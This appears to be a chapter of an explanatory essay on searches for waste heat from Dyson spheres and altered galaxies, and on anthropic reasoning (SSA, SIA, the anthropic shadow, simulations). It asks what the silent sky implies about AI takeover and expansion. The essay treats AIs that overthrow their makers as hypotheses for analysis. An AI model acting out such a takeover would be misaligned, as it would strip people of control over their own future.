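*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* explains that a civilisation in a steady state must get rid of energy as fast as it collects it, most naturally as infrared light. Astronomers can therefore search for waste heat from machines that run on starlight without knowing the machines' shape or purpose. The heat would look the same whether an AI or its makers ran the machines.

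### How warm the machines would be

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that catch the star's light. These are called Dyson spheres, although they could be swarms of separate collectors.

Suppose a sphere of radius R catches all of a star's light and gives it off again as heat from its outer surface. A perfectly black surface at temperature T (in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If L is the star's power output, then

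L = 4πR²σT⁴

The Sun's output is 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. A shell enclosing it at the Earth's distance would have to radiate about 1,360 watts per square metre, so it would settle near 394 K, hotter than boiling water. A warm body emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,898/T micrometres, where T is its temperature in kelvin, which here gives 7 micrometres. On a shell ten times farther out, the same power would spread over a hundred times the area, so the temperature would drop to 125 K and the peak would move to 23 micrometres. Visible light has wavelengths below one micrometre, so a fully enclosed star would disappear in visible light but still give off the same total power as infrared.

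NASA's WISE infrared telescope, launched in 2009, mapped the whole sky at four wavelengths, the two longest being 12 and 22 micrometres. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* describes WISE as a thousand times as sensitive as IRAS, the satellite that most earlier searches used.

The signs astronomers should look for depend on how much energy the machines use. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. An AI that took over and never left its home system could still reach Type II by building a Dyson sphere around its star, so a single Dyson sphere would not be evidence of expansion.

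### Searches for enclosed stars

Early searches covered stars near the Sun. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found no nearly complete Dyson spheres around 545 stars within about 80 light years. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, is a much larger search. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues combined infrared data with measurements from the Gaia satellite for about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They looked for stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres but did not look obviously young, since young stars often have warm dust around them.

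Seven candidates remained, all of them red dwarfs (small, dim stars). Their extra heat would fit structures at 100 to 275 K that catch 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light. *Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found nothing unusual about the stars themselves. Dust from colliding planets could give off this much heat, but astronomers had seen that much dust only around red dwarfs that showed signs of youth.

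A simpler explanation is that a dusty galaxy happens to lie almost directly behind each star. At a wavelength of 12 micrometres, WISE cannot separate objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it would add the galaxy's heat to the star's. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Project Hephaistos*, using James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E from 2025. A sphere at the temperature estimated from the data would be so close to these dim stars that even this telescope could not separate the two. The telescope instead showed that the extra heat came from a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star.

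Most of the other candidates probably have the same explanation. Radio observations had already revealed a galaxy behind candidate G. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence of contamination from a comparison of older images for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for F. The same comparison showed no obvious sign of the galaxy that the Webb telescope saw behind D, so the weak evidence for F is little reason to think that F is different.

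Suazo's team had expected chance alignments with background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. They multiplied this by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives two or three alignments. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added to their light. Multiplying by all five million stars instead gives 60, which is too high because other checks would have removed many of these cases.

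Even if all seven candidates are false, the search is only weak evidence against AIs that stay at home. If the Milky Way has 200 billion stars, the search covered one in 40,000. The Galaxy would need about 120,000 Dyson spheres scattered through it for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Thousands of AIs could therefore have taken over, surrounded their stars and stayed there without anyone noticing. But if an AI had spread through the Galaxy and built collectors around most stars, a large share of the five million stars searched should look unusual.

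The search also relied on stars that Gaia could detect, which excludes any that are completely enclosed. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) proposes looking for complete spheres around red dwarfs and white dwarfs, the small hot remains of dead stars. The Webb telescope could detect such spheres out to about 330 light years. The spheres' infrared light should have a smooth spectrum, without the features that silicate grains give natural dust.

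### Searches for altered galaxies

Other galaxies are a better place than nearby stars to look for an expansion that hasn't reached us, because almost any expansion that set out to fill the Milky Way would have arrived by now. At a tenth of the speed of light, an expansion would cross a galaxy like ours in about a million years. If expansions began at random times over the past five billion years, only about one affected galaxy in 5,000 would be partway through. A partly altered galaxy would therefore more probably be one whose occupants had decided to use only part of its light.

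Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat in the 2015 instalment of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They chose galaxies near and large enough to appear as more than points in WISE images. For each galaxy, they calculated what share of its starlight would have to become waste heat to explain its infrared glow if it contained only old stars and alien machines. Real galaxies also contain warm dust, which adds to the glow, so the calculated share is an upper limit.

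No galaxy came out above 85 per cent, and only 50 were above 50 per cent. The highest was NGC 4355, where matter falling into a giant black hole explains the heat. Others, such as Arp 220, are forming stars very fast. Griffith and colleagues think the heat from all 50 is natural but had not checked this rigorously. Their limits are also weaker for machines that don't run on starlight. A galaxy's occupants could get up to 5.7 times the power of its stars from some other source without exceeding what WISE measured.

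*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) looked for something much colder, a galaxy wrapped in an opaque screen barely warmer than the space around it. Faint microwaves left over from the Big Bang fill that space and give it a temperature of 2.7 K, so a screened galaxy would show up as a slightly warmer patch on the microwave sky. The Planck satellite had mapped that sky, and none of the sources it listed at the relevant frequency had the right spectrum. The result covers some three million galaxies.

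If a search of n objects would have recognised every case and found none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 3/n. This gives the following limits:

| What the search could find | Objects and distance | Highest share that fits the result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars with roughly a tenth of their light turned into heat (Project Hephaistos) | 5 million stars within 1,000 light years | 1 in 1.7 million, if all seven candidates are false | Isolated spheres elsewhere in the Milky Way, and stars too well enclosed for Gaia to see |
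| Galaxies with over 85% of their starlight turned into heat at 100 to 600 K (Griffith and colleagues) | 100,000 galaxies that look larger than points to WISE | 1 in 33,000 | Galaxies whose occupants use less of the light or give off colder heat |
| Whole galaxies screened at about 3 K (Lacki) | 3 million galaxies, within 2.3 billion light years for one like ours | 1 in a million | Partial screens and warmer machines |

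The limit for stars is optimistic, because the checks that remove young and dusty stars could also remove real Dyson spheres. The limits for galaxies apply to the number of galaxies altered, not the number of expansions started. An AI able to travel between galaxies would alter whole groups of neighbours, so three million galaxies are not three million independent tests. Light from the farthest of them left about two billion years ago, so we would not see anything that has happened there since.

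Lacki concludes that galaxy-wide societies are so rare that they basically don't exist in the observable universe. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because three million galaxies are a tiny part of the observable universe and both galaxy searches could miss large expansions.

### Using only some of the light

An AI could occupy most of a galaxy's stars without using much of the galaxy's light. According to Lacki, stars brighter than the Sun emit about 97 per cent of the light. An AI that enclosed every star no brighter than the Sun would hold the great majority of stars but capture only about 3 per cent of the light. In a dusty spiral galaxy, natural heat would easily hide the AI's waste heat. In an elliptical galaxy with almost no dust, waste heat equal to even a few per cent of the starlight should stand out.

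Living settlers would have good reason to leave the bright stars alone. Lacki calculates that a habitable shell around the Sun, with walls as heavy as a building's, would weigh about 60 times as much as the Earth. A shell around a brighter star must be larger to stay at a comfortable temperature, so its mass rises in proportion to the star's brightness. A shell around a red giant could need about as much material as the star contains. But an AI wouldn't need floors or comfortable temperatures, so it could use thin collectors. That makes it harder to explain why it would leave most of the energy untouched.

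An expansion might also be hard to see at first. Griffith and colleagues note that humanity's solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while its most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. Machines could therefore reach many stars long before anyone could enclose one in solar panels. This does not explain why an expansion would still be hard to see after a billion years.

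### Very cold heat and natural dust

An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible would have a reason to run its machines cold. Colder machines get slightly more useful work from starlight and can do much more computing with it. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of the heat it receives into work, so for starlight at 5,000 K the limit is 94 per cent if the waste heat leaves at 300 K and 99.94 per cent if it leaves at 3 K. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The same energy could therefore erase a hundred times as many bits at 3 K as at 300 K.

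The waste heat could pass through several shells, each using the heat of the one inside it, until the outermost was almost as cold as space. But that shell would still have to radiate all the power, and a cold surface emits very little per square metre. A 3 K shell around the Sun would need a radius of about half a light year, by the formula for a shell adjusted for the cosmic microwave background it would absorb.

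Lacki thinks a galaxy could contain enough material for a screen this cold if its builders used dust-sized machines with thin wire antennas. Such antennas can absorb long-wavelength light as well as ordinary dust grains do, with a thousandth of the mass. He suggests that AIs might live in this dust, since they could tolerate the cold. A whole galaxy screened this way would still be visible, because it would give off its heat as microwaves, at wavelengths the Planck satellite observed.

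Machines would be harder to detect at temperatures between those two searches. A galaxy full of machines at 30 K would shine most at about 100 micrometres, far beyond WISE's longest wavelength. Dust in ordinary star-forming galaxies absorbs about half of their visible and ultraviolet light and glows at around 20 K, so the heat alone would not reveal the machines. The missing starlight might reveal them, because a spiral galaxy's brightness is closely related to how fast it rotates, and one that has lost most of its visible light should be too dim for its speed. In 1999, James Annis checked 163 galaxies and found none with 75 per cent or more of its light missing. That is a small sample, and the search couldn't rule out galaxies with a third of their light missing.

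Dust in the Milky Way also hides many of the galaxy's own stars. A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argued that we usually couldn't tell a star behind dust from one inside a Dyson sphere. The post's writer replied that dust dims many neighbouring stars at once, in a recognisable pattern, but conceded that isolated Dyson spheres could exist unnoticed.

### Waiting for a colder universe

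The universe cools as it expands, so by Landauer's principle an AI could do far more computing with the same energy if it waited. In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that this could explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. In their aestivation hypothesis (the word means sleeping through a hot season), old civilisations have already gathered what they need and will stay mostly inactive until the universe is much colder. Sandberg and his colleagues estimated that waiting could increase total computing by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

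Robin Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that there is no need to wait. The estimate assumes that a computer can get rid of the disorder it creates only by heating the cosmic background. But a computer can also transfer its disorder to matter that is not in its most disordered state, and today's universe is full of such matter. Each bit of remaining order can erase one bit of error, and waiting for a colder background doesn't increase that amount.

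That reply removes the main reason for waiting. Even if an AI waited anyway, it would be strange to leave the stars burning. The Sun loses about four million tonnes of mass every second as light, and an AI saving energy for the future would presumably want to keep it. If the AI took stars apart to stop the loss, their galaxies would go dark. If it captured their light and stored the energy, it would give off less waste heat, but the starlight would still be missing. Waiting therefore explains an ordinary-looking sky only if the AI cares enormously about future computing and still lets most of its fuel burn away.

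### Machines that use very little

An alien AI would be most likely to escape notice if it used very little energy. Ivliev imagines up to a billion small probes. If each used a kilowatt, together they would use 10¹² watts, which is less than humanity uses today and about one part in 400 trillion of the Sun's output. No survey of stars or galaxies could find them, and Ivliev predicts that the only traces would be things like small artefacts, local mining or odd groups of planets. Probes this sparse don't count as expansion, but an AI might decide it needs nothing more.

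An AI might also use a lot of energy only briefly. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, launching probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies takes six hours of the Sun's total output. An AI that collected this energy and then left its star alone would have been visible for only a few decades, mostly while it was building mirrors. Telescopes sensitive enough to see this have existed for less than a century, so they would probably have missed it. But the galaxies where the probes landed would look natural only if the machines also left nearly all the stars there alone.

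### Guessing what a superintelligence would build

The commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* who raised the problem of dust also thought that searching for Dyson spheres might be a mistake, and that we may be like squirrels who assume a superintelligence would pile up enormous heaps of nuts. The writer accepted that this was quite possible but replied that a Dyson sphere must still radiate nearly as much energy as its star, whatever its purpose. Shifting the heat to microwaves would leave unexplained bright spots.

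The reply is right about machines that run on starlight and follow known physics, but the squirrel objection also covers machines that don't need starlight. The commenter later suggested that an AI might compute inside black holes or with dark matter, the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter in the universe. Nobody knows whether dark matter can support computing. An AI would also begin with ordinary matter and starlight, which would still be useful to it after it found something better, so it would need a reason to stop using them before it left no trace.

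We can't rule out such a reason, so the objection does weaken premise 7, that we would know if an expanding AI were within view. But *every* expansion in view would have to be inconspicuous, and an expansion that nobody can see may still arrive. Take the earlier example of ten expected expansions in our past light cone. If they spread at half the speed of light, an average of 1.25 should have reached us by now and 8.75 should be in view but not yet here. If h is the chance that an expansion in view escapes notice, then

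chance of silence = exp(−1.25 − 8.75(1 − h))

If we would notice every expansion (h = 0), the chance of silence is 0.0045 per cent, as before. It rises to 0.4 per cent if half of them escape notice, 12 per cent if nine in ten do, and 29 per cent if they all do. In the formula, each expansion escapes notice independently of the others. If we are instead 90 per cent sure that some general fact about technology lets them all escape notice, the chance of silence is 26 per cent.

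Invisibility does much less to explain why we have found no sign of an expansion if expansions are fast, because most of them should have reached us already. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the chance of finding no sign of any would be only 0.07 per cent, even if every expansion still on its way were invisible.

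## Whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence

If an alien AI had absorbed the Earth long ago, nobody here would be asking about it. The commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* who proposed very fast expansion pointed out that anyone who wonders about expanding AIs lives on a planet that none has reached, however common such AIs are. Some people conclude from this that our survival proves nothing.

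The objection to counting our survival as evidence relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations leave anyone there to observe them. The objection applies to the untouched Earth but not to the empty sky, since people could have seen an expansion in a distant galaxy and lived to describe it. But if expansions travel at extremely close to the speed of light, people on untouched planets would usually see an empty sky anyway. The argument from silence is then weak unless our survival also counts as evidence.

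*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* draws an inference from survival alone. The post considers killer machines that travel faster than light, which nobody could see coming. It argues that if humanity turns out not to be doomed by AI, our existence suggests either that such travel is impossible or that ruin by AI is highly unusual among civilisations, at least insofar as we might not be the first. This inference depends on whether survivors can learn anything from having survived.

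### The prisoner and the firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss. It is true that he wouldn't be there to think about it if they hadn't missed, but he would be foolish to settle for that explanation.

Suppose that before the shooting he thought there was only a one in a million chance that the marksmen had orders to miss, and that a marksman who tries to hit him misses one time in ten. The chance that all fifty miss by accident is 10⁻⁵⁰. After surviving, he should think orders to miss about 10⁴⁴ times as likely as luck.

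A prisoner who survives a firing squad can treat his survival as evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, because he would almost certainly live if they did and almost certainly die if they didn't. If he observes anything, he will observe that he is alive, whatever they intended, but that doesn't make his survival equally likely in both cases. Similarly, we could not have observed an Earth that an AI had absorbed, but it doesn't follow that an untouched Earth was likely.

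### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of the most destructive natural disasters. Scientists estimate how often giant asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt partly from traces on Earth, but nobody could find traces of a recent disaster that had killed everyone. For example, an asteroid 100 kilometres across can't have hit the Earth in the last million years, or we wouldn't be here. The anthropic shadow is the range of histories that nobody would be alive to observe.

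In their simplest model, a disaster happens with probability P during some period, and people survive it with probability Q. Among the histories that leave someone alive, the share that include the disaster is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this share is 9 per cent, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues think we should have no confidence in estimates based on history when the event would certainly wipe us out. They recommend evidence from elsewhere. For instance, astronomers can count the stars in our part of the Galaxy to judge the risk that a passing star will throw the Earth out of its orbit.

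For an AI that absorbs every planet it reaches, Q is zero. If the argument is right, we can't infer from Earth's long undisturbed history that such AIs are rare, and we would have to rely on what we see in other galaxies.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the shadow biases estimates of this kind, and the same model gives a reason to agree. Suppose we want to estimate P from the record. The chance that no disaster happens, leaving a clean record and someone to read it, is 1 − P. This doesn't depend on Q, so a clean record is equally good evidence for a low P whether the disaster would have killed everyone or no one. If we start out thinking that P is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, a clean record lowers the chance that it is 0.9 from 50 to 10 per cent.

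We can infer a great deal about the risk of a fatal disaster from being alive, and the record adds nothing further. The factor of 5.5 comes from treating survival as a condition without also counting it as evidence, which is the same mistake the prisoner made. Toby Crisford made a similar criticism in 2022. He found that the anthropic shadow could return if there are very many inhabited worlds, but only with a strange choice of which observers to count.

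### Two ways to reason about being here

The prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired and could wonder whether he would survive, but no humans existed two billion years ago to wonder whether an alien AI would reach Earth. If one had arrived then, it would have destroyed microbes, and humans would never have existed. To treat our survival as evidence, as the prisoner does, we need a rule for what to infer from our own existence, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

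Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class, the group you count as similar enough that you could have been any of them. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it predicts.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu retells an example that illustrates the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You are one of them, and you then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

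| | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely when you wake. You are certain to see a low number after heads, but have only a one in a hundred chance of seeing one after tails, so seeing one makes heads very likely. Under SIA, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people, and seeing a low number brings the odds back to exactly even.

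If we replace room numbers with birth order, the SSA result becomes the doomsday argument. On that argument, we should expect humanity to end fairly soon, because we would be unusually early if a vast number of people were still to come. Many people prefer SIA because it blocks this conclusion, but SIA also has an awkward consequence. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA can conclude, without any experiment, that the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any alternative to SIA has to accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. A few people reject both rules because they think we should take who and when we are as a starting point for reasoning, rather than treat ourselves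 as a random sample.

The rules agree about the anthropic shadow in simple cases. One example is a world that lasts at most two years, with one person alive in each year it reaches. The chance that a disaster ends it after the first year is either one in two or one in ten, and we start out thinking these equally likely. Under either rule, someone who finds themselves in the second year should lower their probability for the more dangerous possibility from 50 to 36 per cent.

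Theories of anthropic reasoning disagree about alien AI because a hypothesis about AI also affects how many civilisations we could have found ourselves in. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats us as a random member of some reference class of observers, much depends on who is in the class. If it contains only young civilisations on planets that nobody has reached, every member sees an untouched planet under every hypothesis, so survival is no evidence, as the original objection says. If it also includes everyone who lives in settled galaxies, our position is improbable under hypotheses with many settlers. An AI with no experiences would add no observers to the class, so this version of SSA may count more heavily against the hypothesis that civilisations keep control of their AI and fill space with people than against AI takeover.

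Under SIA, survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* considers an objection to this. We know so much about our planet, including its mass, its history and the chemistry of its air, that no other planet within any reasonable distance could match it all. The number of other civilisations therefore seems irrelevant, since none of them could contain us. The writer later withdrew the objection, using an example with four planets. If life arises on only one of them, there is a one in four chance that it arises on Earth, and if it arises on all four, we are certain to be here. Our existence is therefore four times as probable in the second case, however much we know about our own planet.

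In the earlier worked example, someone starts with a 70 per cent chance that civilisations are rare and a 50 per cent chance that takeover is likely. If AIs that take over always expand and other civilisations never do, the silence lowers the probability that takeover is likely to 46 per cent. SSA with the narrow reference class also gives 46 per cent if expansions travel at half the speed of light. SIA gives about one in 16,000, because the case where civilisations are common contains 100,000 times as many of them and can be silent only if takeover is unlikely.

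### Why SIA puts the filter ahead of us

The self-indication assumption (SIA) can reverse the conclusion that civilisations are probably rare. Before applying SIA, the LessWrong commenter's rough calculation gave 87.5 per cent to "rare" and 6.25 per cent each to "common but invisible" and "common but self-destroying". Applying SIA practically eliminates "rare", because so few civilisations would be in our position if it were true, and leaves the other two at 50 per cent each. If "common" meant a billion times as many civilisations as "rare", the chance of "rare" would be about one in 140 million. The commenter set aside the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, which changes the answer.

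Grace had published the general argument in March 2010. Hanson explains it in *Very Bad News* using her diagram of three possible worlds, each with three planets. A filter stops all but one planet in each world, but at different stages: before life, before intelligence, or before space colonisation. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, while all three do in the third. If we start by thinking the worlds equally likely and then count the planets at our stage, three of the five are in the third world, so the probability that the filter is still ahead of us rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

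Real filters could produce a much larger shift. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, considers someone who sees only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects nearly all of it to be behind us. Under SIA, this person should become fairly confident that a large filter lies ahead. If the whole filter is a factor of 10²⁰, Hanson's minimum figure, then moving half of it into the future makes the past easier by a factor of 10¹⁰, so ten billion times as many civilisations reach our stage. The odds that half the filter is ahead of us, compared with all of it being behind us, therefore go from a billion to one against to ten to one in favour.

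The thesis also applies SSA and full non-indexical conditioning, which weights each possible world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences and usually gives much the same answers as SIA. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* explains that SSA generally points the same way but affects only steps between stages in the reference class. For example, if the class includes future people who have escaped many dangers, SSA makes those dangers look worse, since fewer survivors would make us less unusual. Grace concludes that if we trust one of the three rules, we should raise our estimate of extinction risk, even without deciding which rule is right. But the thesis also reports that SSA gives different results for some choices.

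Hanson, who already preferred self-indication to self-sampling, was persuaded and wrote in "Very Bad News" that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

### What this implies about expanding AI

This is why Grace thinks that SIA makes an AI explosion, which requires almost none of the filter to lie ahead, much less likely. A commenter on "Anthropic principles agree on bigger future" concluded that AI is then less of a concern relative to other existential risks. SIA increases those other risks.

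The formula for silence shows how large the effect can be, in a calculation that isn't Grace's. Since the chance of silence is exp(−Nq), where q is the chance that one civilisation leads to expansion, the expected number of civilisations that see what we see is proportional to N exp(−Nq). SIA weights each hypothesis by this number. Suppose our uncertainty about N is spread evenly over many powers of ten. The starting probability of each value of N is then proportional to 1/N, which cancels the N that SIA introduced. What remains is exp(−Nq), and adding it up over all values of N gives

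weight under SIA = 1/q

A hypothesis on which one civilisation in a hundred expands gets a hundred times the weight of one on which all of them expand. The table applies this weighting to t = 0.99 (takeover is likely) and t = 0.01, which again start with a probability of 50 per cent each. For comparison, the third column doesn't use SIA and spreads N from 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁰.

| a | b | Probability that takeover is likely, without SIA | The same, with SIA |
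|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 49% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 48% | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 52% | 99% |

Without SIA, the silence hardly changes the estimated chance of takeover in any row, because it is mostly evidence that civilisations are rare. SIA favours the largest N compatible with the silence, so q has to account for the silence instead. Even with SIA, the estimate doesn't change when a and b are equal. If takeover prevents expansion, as in the last row, SIA makes it almost certain that takeover is likely.

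The fourth row looks very reassuring, but it assumes that only an AI that has taken over would ever expand. It also starts from complete confidence that such an AI would. Someone less sure about both might begin with four equally likely accounts of what happens to 99 civilisations in every hundred:

| Usual fate of a civilisation | q | Before | After, with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and expands | 0.99 | 25% | 0.5% |
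| It keeps control of its AI and expands | 0.99 | 25% | 0.5% |
| AI takes over, then stays at home or perishes | 0.01 | 25% | 49.5% |
| It stays at home or dies out without a takeover | 0.01 | 25% | 49.5% |

(In the last two rows, the remaining civilisation in every hundred does expand.) The probability that takeover is the usual fate is 50 per cent both before and after applying SIA. But SIA shifts nearly all of that probability from AIs that expand to AIs that don't, and the makers lose control in both cases. Humanity's chance of keeping control and settling the Galaxy also collapses.

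### What a search of the sky adds under SIA

Olson and Ord reached the same weight of 1/q with a full model of an expanding universe, in which civilisations spread much as they do in the grabby aliens model. They assume that we have no idea how often civilisations appear, so they treat every power of ten for that rate as equally likely. They also assume that our beliefs about the rate, q and the speed are independent. The range of rates must be wide, but they think the required limits are modest.

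SIA gives more weight to slow expansion too, but a perfect search that finds no expansions cancels that effect. The estimate of q stays the same whether or not the search finds any expansions, because the search measures the number of expansions, which depends on N multiplied by q. When N could be almost anything, some value of N will fit the result for any q, so even an empty sky isn't evidence that civilisations rarely expand.

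In this model, all the evidence about q comes from the fact that Earth is untouched, which was dismissed in the original objection. SIA favours a low q even before anyone looks through a telescope, because a low q leaves more untouched planets on which people like us could appear. This result depends on wide uncertainty about N. Someone with good independent evidence that civilisations are common could still learn about q by observing the sky.

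Olson and Ord thought their result was bad news for human survival. They split q into a product of separate probabilities, such as the chance of surviving until the necessary technology exists and the chance of expanding after that. SIA then weights the possible values of each factor in inverse proportion to their size, so low values become more probable. A harmless cause, such as a widespread preference for staying at home, can't explain the whole shift, because every independent danger that all civilisations must face on the way to expansion also becomes more probable.

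AI takeover fits this pattern only if it makes expansion less likely. Disease or nuclear war can only reduce a civilisation's chance of spreading, but a takeover replaces one possible coloniser with another. SIA therefore makes takeover more probable if a is below b and less probable if a is above b.

If humanity began to expand, the pessimism about q would end, because our success would be evidence for a high q that exactly cancels SIA's shift toward a low one. Olson and Ord observe that this knowledge would come too late to guide us.

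Olson and Ord also propose a test. Because SIA makes low speeds more likely, it predicts that engineers will find fast travel between stars surprisingly hard. For example, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into frustrating difficulties. If much higher speeds came to look practical, SIA or the model would be wrong, and the prediction about human survival would lose its support too. But the empty sky weakens this test because it cancels some or all of the extra weight SIA gives to low speeds. Olson and Ord leave open how many expansions existing observations should have revealed.

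### Cook's comparison of the rules

In his 2022 extension of the grabby aliens model, Tristan Cook started from a range of beliefs similar to the one Sandberg and colleagues drew from published guesses. He then took into account that we belong to an advanced civilisation, that it appeared about 4.5 billion years into the roughly 5.5 billion years that Earth stays habitable, and that we see no loud civilisations.

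With SIA, he became almost certain that many loud civilisations exist or will exist in the part of the universe that we could ever affect. With SSA, counting observers in all advanced civilisations, he was about 85 per cent confident that there are none. The SSA result reverses if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, because we then need loud civilisations to explain why we appeared so early.

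One of the worlds that best fit both rules has about 7,000 loud civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe. They already hold 22 per cent of that region, and only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours ever become loud. The first would probably become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one within the next century is about one in twenty million.

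SIA also gives some support to the premise that earlier civilisations existed, and it is the rule most favourable to that premise. Using it, Cook found about an 80 per cent chance that at least one arose in our past light cone, given that we don't live in a loud civilisation's territory. The chance falls to about 50 per cent once he also takes into account that we see no loud civilisations.

We can also avoid choosing between the rules by asking how to act. Lukas Finnveden took a decision-theoretic approach of this kind in 2019, and Cook later did too. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations in our position under one hypothesis and one under another, and that everyone in the same position makes the same choice. A choice then has a thousand times the total effect under the first hypothesis. Someone who cares about total well-being should act as though that hypothesis were a thousand times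 as likely, without believing it any more than before. In Cook's results, such a person acts much like someone who accepts SIA, and someone who cares about average well-being acts much like someone who accepts SSA. So part of the disagreement about what our survival shows may be about values.

### If we are in a simulation

SIA counts everyone with experiences like ours, including any people living in computer simulations. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies could run detailed simulations of young civilisations, whose inhabitants would also see an empty sky. In a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu argues that this possibility undercuts Grace's conclusion about the filter.

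The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that can almost never run many, or we are almost certainly in one. The first two would mean few or no simulated people, so SIA counts heavily against them. Suppose that, per galaxy, an expanding civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many observers like us as would exist if young civilisations were common and always failed. SIA would then favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one.

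SIA now most favours hypotheses on which somebody expands and turns most of the available resources into computers. About one expansion per reachable region is enough, so it hardly matters whether that region has one civilisation that is certain to expand or a million that each have a one in a million chance. SIA therefore no longer supports a late filter for unsimulated civilisations, and it no longer constrains t either. The simulators could be AIs that overthrew their makers or AIs that still obey them. If either kind would run more simulations of people like us, perhaps to estimate what rivals it might meet, SIA would favour that kind, but nobody knows which it would be.

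Doubting that simulated people could have experiences makes little difference, because even a small chance that they could, multiplied by trillions of them, outweighs everyone on real planets. Xu points out that Grace's argument already relies on the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, so its supporters can't easily reject that reasoning here. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and prefers an approach based on decisions. An opponent of SIA could take this as a reason to trust neither conclusion.

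The original argument has a good reply. If we are not in a simulation, the simulated copies of us no longer count, so SIA favours worlds with many real civilisations at our stage, which restores the full weight of 1/q. If we are in a simulation, our prospects are poor for a different reason. Simulating a young civilisation in detail takes far less computation than simulating one that has spread to the stars, so most simulations probably stop before that point, which would be an obstacle in the inhabitants' future even if their simulators never faced one.

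The two cases also differ in how much our choices matter. An unsimulated humanity could affect a vast future, while a simulated one may have little time left. People who care mainly about the long-term future might therefore act as if they were unsimulated even if they think this is unlikely, and Grace's argument would still be relevant to their decisions. Not everyone in the discussion agreed. One participant tentatively thought the number of late filters in the simulators' universe could also matter for decisions.

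Cook reported that SIA no longer implied doom when he included simulated people. A commenter answered that it still implied doom for us, since we would almost certainly be in a short-lived simulation. They were partly using "doom" to mean different things. It could mean that someone switches off a simulation, that an AI turns the real Earth into paperclips, or that intelligence never leaves the real Earth. If we are unsimulated, SIA makes it more probable that intelligence never leaves Earth, but less probable that an AI turns Earth into paperclips, because such an AI would probably go on to other stars.
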